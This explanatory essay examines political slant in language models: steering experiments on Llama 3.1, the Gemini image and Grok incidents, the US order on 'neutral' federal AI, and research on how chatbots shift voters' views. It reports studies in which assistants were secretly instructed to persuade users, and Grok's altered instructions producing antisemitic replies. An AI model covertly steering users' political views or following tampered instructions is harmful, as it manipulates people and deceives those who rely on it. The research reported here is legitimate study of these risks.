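A model can give balanced answers and still retain everything it learned about partisan writing. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using the partisan direction from the earlier study of congressional tweets.

Tam gave both the base model and the assistant 84 unfinished sentences. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the assistant described the proposal neutrally. Along the partisan direction, the base model's scores spanned a range of 1.75 and the assistant's only 0.40. Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as left or right, because the direction comes from the assistant.

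Tam then tried pushing both models the same way. A tool called a sparse autoencoder had split their internal activity into narrower features, including one that responded to attacks on Joe Biden and another that responded to progressive advocacy. While each model was writing, Tam added one of these features to its hidden state:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the push. With α at 6, the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", and the progressive feature made it call them "a moral imperative". The assistant described the programmes' aims in both cases.

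Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's writing without removing it. One piece of evidence for this, that the push moved both models' partisan scores by exactly the same amount, is weaker than it looks. In any model, whatever it has learned, adding αd changes the score by α times the overlap between d and the partisan direction.

The earlier study provides better evidence, because pushing the assistant along the whole partisan direction did make it write partisan text. Together, the two studies suggest that small pushes have little effect on the assistant, but that it still contains structure through which a different push can make its text partisan. The prompt format may explain part of this resistance, since an assistant tends to treat an unfinished sentence as a request for information.

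The assistant's average score was also slightly on the Republican side, although Tam judged its text neutral. Most of this offset was a constant that came from the tweets used to build the tool, and some came from a formal, list-like style that Republican members of Congress used more often. An auditor should therefore read the answers before treating a probe's score as a measure of slant.

Evidence from one model with 8 billion parameters is enough to show that balanced answers do not prove the partisan structure has gone, but not that other models work the same way. Many newer models rely on reinforcement learning, which Llama 3.1's post-training did not use, and outsiders cannot examine the internal activity of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The remaining structure is not necessarily a defect, but a company that fine-tunes an assistant or gives it a persona should retest the assistant's political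 answers.

### Two corrections that went wrong

In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Users had found that it drew German soldiers of the Second World War as Black or Asian, and popes as women. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

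The training images are an unlikely cause, because real photographs of those soldiers overwhelmingly show white men. Google had tuned the feature to show more than one type of person when a user asked for, say, a footballer. This worked for footballers, but the same tuning failed when a user asked for a pope.

xAI's chatbot Grok went wrong twice in 2025. In May it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing those instructions.

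In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed a software update that had reactivated outdated instructions for about 16 hours. These included instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so its replies to extremist posts could be extremist too. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause.

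Outsiders cannot fully check these accounts, which come from the companies themselves, but the timing supports xAI's. Grok's behaviour changed within hours, far too quickly for a new round of pretraining. Its training corpus still matters, since an instruction cannot draw out antisemitic themes that a model has never learned, but the instructions explain why those themes appeared when they did. Developers should test a correction on cases where it should not apply, such as popes, and on hostile posts as well as polite questions.

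### What a neutral answer would be

Developers also disagree about what the correction should aim for. For example, there are at least four defensible ways to answer a user who asks whether voters should have to show photo identification.

The model could decline to take a side on political questions. This avoids pushing millions of people in one direction, but someone has to decide which questions count as political. A model that declined to say whether slavery was wrong would be useless as a moral guide, and one that declined only on topics sensitive to one party would be slanted. Refusing also leaves users without information they may need.

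The model could set out the main views and let users decide for themselves. For example, it could present the views that requiring voters to show identification deters fraud and that it keeps some eligible people from voting. As with equal shares in a corpus, equal space can make unequal evidence look equal, and the developer has to choose which views count as "main".

Following expert consensus solves part of the problem of correcting slant. On voter ID laws, for example, researchers can estimate how often impersonation happens and how many voters lack identification, but they have no special authority on how much fraud would justify turning away one eligible voter. Experts may also share a political outlook that affects which questions they study.

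Matching the user's values respects differences in what people want, and it may be the most useful approach for someone drafting a speech. But two neighbours could then receive different accounts of the same law, each confirming what they already thought. Tam points out that a model good at inferring what its user wants to hear can use that ability to give different people different answers to the same question.

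The best aim depends on the request. Matching expert consensus makes sense for factual questions, presenting the main views for disputes about values, and arguing the user's stated position for a persuasive essay. The developer still has to decide which kind of request each one is, and that is partly a political judgment. Phan and colleagues suggest that developers could take policy positions from a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates and makes recommendations. That would make the choice more legitimate, though not neutral.

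Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that full political neutrality is impossible for an AI system. Every answer has to select facts, put them in some order and use particular words. "Undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" both suggest a view, and a writer who avoids both still has to choose a third term. This argument is convincing, but some answers are still less slanted than others. An answer can apply the same standards of evidence to both sides, and an auditor can check whether it does.

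### The US order on neutral AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that limits federal agencies to buying language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan, and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them. The order does not regulate models sold to the public.

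It cites the Gemini images, without naming Google, as the result of training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Google attributed them to a correction that went too far. Both accounts trace the images to the developer's choices but differ on the reasons for those choices.

The word "intentionally" makes this ban apply more clearly to post-training and instructions than to the corpus, because a lean that a model picked up from Common Crawl is hard to call intentional. The broader demand for nonpartisan tools could still cover both.

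In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how agencies should apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires new contracts to include terms on the two principles. Vendors must supply a usage policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, results of bias tests and details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance sets no minimum score for models. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them anyway. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

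Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that OMB's guidance reads more like the rules for high-risk contracts than the order's attack on "wokeness". It restates the neutrality principle but drops the order's phrase "such as DEI". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had described DEI as the order's main target.

Agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies. The Energy Department issued its instructions in May in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The March draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, met substantial opposition from industry, and the agency published a revised version in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). One trade group objected that contractors who resell or host other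 companies' models cannot guarantee that those models are neutral, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

The final version is much milder. It drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. If the government ends a contract because the vendor broke the terms, the policy caps the vendor's liability for removing the model at 25% of the affected order.

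Critics still object to the vague wording. Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who considers the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an agency could still put political pressure on a vendor, but has less room to do so than under the earlier drafts.

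Some free-market critics agree that neutrality is hard to define. In R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Mark Dalton asks what a separate Pentagon requirement for "model objectivity" would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

The order remains in force. GSA's clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that a formal rulemaking will follow. The next day, the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates and told them compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Contracting officers now have standard wording, but neither the order nor OMB's guidance specifies how to measure ideological neutrality.

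## Judging the effect on democratic debate

The argument that propaganda in training data threatens democracy has five steps:

1. People ask models about politics.
2. The answers carry a slant.
3. Readers cannot see where the slant came from.
4. Their views shift.
5. Because a few models serve very many people, the range of views in society narrows.

The second step has good support on some subjects, such as Chinese-language answers about China's government, and much less on others. The rest of the argument depends on how people use chatbots, which researchers have studied through surveys, conversation logs and experiments with voters.

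### How many people ask

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They estimate that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find political information relevant to their vote. In the same survey, only 9% of respondents named chatbots as a source of political information over the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television.

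American figures are similar. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections in mid-October 2026. About half of adults use chatbots for something. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 11% get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024, while 42% get it from social media that often. Only 7% had much trust in information about the government from chatbots, the lowest of the 15 sources in the poll. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

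These surveys probably miss some exposure. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% of registered voters planned to ask chatbots for political information, but predicted that many more would come across AI summaries in Google's search results.

Conversation logs show what people ask for. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. The definition is broad and includes help with a benefits form. Most users wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated an opinion. The collections are not representative samples, but the 3.9% helps in interpreting OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. If 3.9% of responses were political, then up to

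0.01 / 3.9 ≈ 0.26%

of the political ones could be biased by OpenAI's measure, or about one in 390.

People who use chatbots for news tend to follow it closely already. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across the countries it surveys, with higher use among the youngest adults (17%) and people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%). Only 1% of people surveyed call chatbots their main source. Most users therefore have other accounts of the news to compare with a chatbot's answer, which should limit the effect of any slant.

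A chatbot can also harm voters without being politically biased. Just before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting basic voting facts wrong.

### Whether readers can see the source

Readers of a party newspaper know who publishes it and can discount its claims. A chatbot "severs information and opinion from their source", as Waight's team puts it in a passage that Hendrix (2026) quotes in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*. A chatbot with live web search can at least link to a page, but an answer that comes from training usually has no single source to link to, because thousands of documents contributed to it.

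Not everyone follows the links that chatbots provide. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That is about 44% of those users, though people may overstate how often they check. The equivalent figure for search was 19% of all respondents, but comparing it with the 4% makes chatbots look worse than they are, because so few respondents used them for news.

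Many users also assume that chatbots are neutral. In the British survey, 62% of people who had used one for political information saw no partisan bias. Waight and colleagues fear that hiding the source makes state propaganda more persuasive, but they did not test whether readers believe the same answer more when its source is not labeled.

### Models with instructions to persuade

The largest persuasion effects come from models that researchers have instructed to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 moved people's agreement with a statement by between 9 and 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month later, between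 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Instructing models to supply facts and evidence made them more persuasive than any other instruction, including to tell stories or make moral appeals. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, so post-training can affect persuasion a good deal, whatever the corpus contained.

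Talking with a model can also change people's opinions of candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports an effect of 3.9 points in the United States, about four times that of political advertisements, and larger effects in the other two countries. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. It also quotes the commentators Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that such persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'" and spread inaccuracies unevenly. An uneven corpus could therefore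 make a model argue more accurately for one side than for the other.

People in these experiments were paid to discuss politics with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the ordinary assistant and had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

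| Shift in the intended direction | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The one-point shift in support is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues put the small effect down to a lack of opportunity. About 40% of the stealth group never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics. That explains only part of the gap, though. If the people who never saw an argument did not move, the average effect on the rest was

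0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

which is still less than a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how mild the stealth arguments were, since the assistant raised the subject in passing and at most once per session.

A smaller test in the same project is closer to how a learned slant might work. The team paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. A one-sided account can therefore have a moderate effect when the user is already asking about the subject.

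To see what such effects could mean in a vote, suppose half of all adults use chatbots, every chatbot leans the same way on a ballot question, and the lean moves users by one point. The result shifts by 0.5 points. If instead 8% of adults each have one openly persuasive conversation, the shift is

0.08 × 21 ≈ 1.7 points

Either effect could decide a very close vote. But the team chose basic income partly because people's views on it are easy to change, whereas party loyalties are much firmer. Much of the effect would also fade before polling day, and rival campaigns can use the same tools.

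### Models that merely lean

A slant from training data comes with no instruction to persuade anyone, so the most relevant experiments are those that give the model no such instruction. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but this effect came from the models that researchers had told to argue for one side. The team detected no persuasion by models without that instruction, and could rule out even the smallest effect it had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

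In contrast, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), an earlier study, reports that models moved voters towards Joe Biden during the 2024 campaign even without instructions to persuade. The results may differ because *Hidden Persuaders* asked about candidates, while Aldahoul and colleagues asked about policies. For policies, the result of Aldahoul and colleagues is the better guide because they set their threshold beforehand. But it covers only one conversation with models that mostly have mild leanings on American issues, so it provides little evidence about a model that describes China's government in the government's own terms.

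Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested a stronger political bias. They instructed GPT-3.5 to be liberal, conservative or neutral and had 299 Democrats and Republicans use it for two tasks, without telling them that it might be biased. In one task, participants divided a city's budget. Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised funding for veterans by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked with the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6 points.

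In the other task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most began by asking what the subject was, as they might with a search engine. Several groups' opinions moved towards the model's slant, and people who noticed the bias moved about as much as those who did not. That comparison was not randomised, but it is a reason to doubt that a warning label would be enough. The effects were probably larger than a bias learned in training would produce on a familiar dispute, because the subjects were unfamiliar and the model had explicit instructions to be biased.

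Reading about a subject can change people's minds, so a change of mind after using a chatbot does not prove that the chatbot was slanted. In a trial with 1,147 British participants, Luettgau and colleagues had some people research political topics with a chatbot and others with a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. Both also moved slightly towards progressive positions, with no difference between them. A researcher who had tested only the chatbot might have attributed the whole shift to the chatbot's political slant.

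In a further trial with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to persuade or flatter its users made no difference either. This seems to contradict the much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. One likely reason is that participants were looking up facts instead of debating an opinion. About half the time, the persuasive model also argued for what the person already believed.

Other experiments also found reassuring effects on knowledge. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that Americans learned roughly as much about crime rates and vaccine safety from ChatGPT as from Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide. These voters were better at answering in-depth questions and less overconfident than voters who used the guide alone. Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine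 trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

These benefits depend on the model being reasonably accurate. Luettgau and colleagues did not test models known for a strong slant, and they note that such models might change beliefs more.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

People also use models to write, and someone who asks for a draft may publish its slant under their own name. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. According to independent judges, the assistant changed what people wrote. It also changed the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

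*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people writing with an assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and extending the ones on the screen. A slanted assistant could therefore have some influence even if the writer rejects many of its suggestions, because the rejected ideas still affect which points the piece addresses. But the assistant in the 2023 experiment was deliberately slanted, so the result shows that this influence is possible, not how much a typical model has.

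### Whether the range of views narrows

A shared model could make people's opinions more alike without moving the average. Suppose each conversation moves a user a fraction λ of the way towards the model's position m. A person whose view was x then has the view

x′ = (1 − λ)x + λm

The gap between any two users shrinks to (1 − λ) times its earlier size. If λ is 0.05, one conversation narrows the gap by 5%, and ten would narrow it by about 40% if none of the effect faded. If m equals the average view, the average does not change, so an experiment that measured only the average would not detect the narrowing.

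At present levels of use the effect would be tiny. If 13% of people have one such conversation, m is the average view and the users are as varied as everyone else, the variance of opinion in the whole population falls by

0.13 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 1.3%

The uniformity argument succeeds only if most people use similar models often and the effects last. The models are already fairly similar. In Alali's audit, nine models took the same side on 11 of 24 disputes. But the experiments with uninstructed models suggest that λ is close to zero on ordinary policy questions.

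There is little direct evidence of an effect on democratic debate. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of people's essays depended on how varied their writing assistant's suggestions were. Similar essays are only weak evidence that political opinions would become similar across a country.

Users can also switch to another model, but this protects the range of views only if the models differ. People may also choose whichever chatbot agrees with them, which would make debate more divided, the opposite of what the uniformity argument predicts.

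### What free debate is for

Whether any of this harms democracy depends on what open debate is supposed to achieve. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known account in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that a silenced opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it come to hold the accepted view as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. Mill therefore wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them. A chatbot's summary of the other side doesn't meet that standard, although it may tell readers more than they would otherwise have looked for.

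Theorists of public deliberation, such as the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, focus more on how citizens argue with one another. In their view, laws are legitimate when citizens could accept them after a free and equal discussion in which people are sincere and reasons count for more than money or power.

The two approaches judge the possible harms differently:

| Harm | Mill | Public deliberation |
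|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | Harmful mainly when nobody challenges it | Harmful because citizens reason from false premises |
| Hidden sponsorship | A lesser harm, since readers can still judge the argument | A serious harm, since nobody can question the real speaker |
| Uniformity | The central harm | Harmful unless agreement comes from open discussion |
| Hostility | Harmful when it frightens unpopular opinions into silence | Harmful because citizens should treat each other as equals |

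Mill thought the worst offence in argument was to suppress facts or misrepresent the other side, but he said that people constantly do this in good faith. His complaint applies to a model that has learned a one-sided selection of facts from its corpus, even though nobody planned it.

Small persuasion effects are a good reason to worry less about uniformity, and chatbots' record of correcting false beliefs is a fairly good reason to worry less about falsehood. Neither addresses the objection to hidden sponsorship. If a citizen reads a ministry's words and has no way of knowing their source, the discussion is already less open than Habermas requires, whether or not the citizen changes their mind. Hostility is a smaller concern for most users at the moment, because post-training seems to remove much of what a model learns from partisan posts.

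### Propaganda that works without persuading

Some propaganda succeeds even if nobody believes it. In a 2015 study, the political scientist Haifeng Huang surveyed Chinese university students. Those with more exposure to state propaganda were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it strong and less willing to take part in dissent. Huang argues that propaganda can work as a signal, because a government that can fill every channel with its message shows that it has the resources to stay in control.

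A chatbot is badly suited to propaganda meant to intimidate people. Such propaganda depends on people recognising that the message comes from the government, and a model that repeats the message in its own words hides that source. Hiding the source may therefore help a government persuade people but make it harder for the government to intimidate them.

Propaganda can also influence which subjects people think about. A model trained on thousands of articles about a government's new railways and very few about its prisons may leave out the prisons when a user asks about the country. The user then has no reason to form or change an opinion about them. Most persuasion experiments would miss this effect because they begin by asking participants about a specific issue, which draws their attention to it.

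A third possibility is that conflicting claims make people give up on finding the truth. In the AP-NORC poll, 34% of Americans expected AI to make it harder to know what is true about the government, and 22% expected AI to make this easier. Nearly two-thirds had at some point cut back on political news because of overload or fatigue. AI is at most one of many causes of that, and the poll cannot measure how much propaganda contributes.

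### The incentive to write for models

Governments and campaigns can try to influence models without proof that it works. State media already publish in bulk, so adjusting some of their output for crawlers takes little extra effort. Waight and colleagues expect their findings to strengthen the incentive to try.

Politicians in democracies also have an incentive to publish text that chatbots will use. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), American campaign strategists have begun publishing more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to pick up, such as bullet points. Current tools probably favour candidates who appear more often in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. This may help voters if it leads candidates to state their positions clearly, but it disadvantages candidates with little money for publicity.

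A campaign that publishes its programme under its own name is taking part in open debate, even if it wrote it with chatbots in mind. Secret sponsorship is harder to defend, and a website notice disclosing the sponsor does not fully solve the problem. The sites that Clock Tower X runs for Israel carry such a notice, for example, but a chatbot can repeat their claims without mentioning it.
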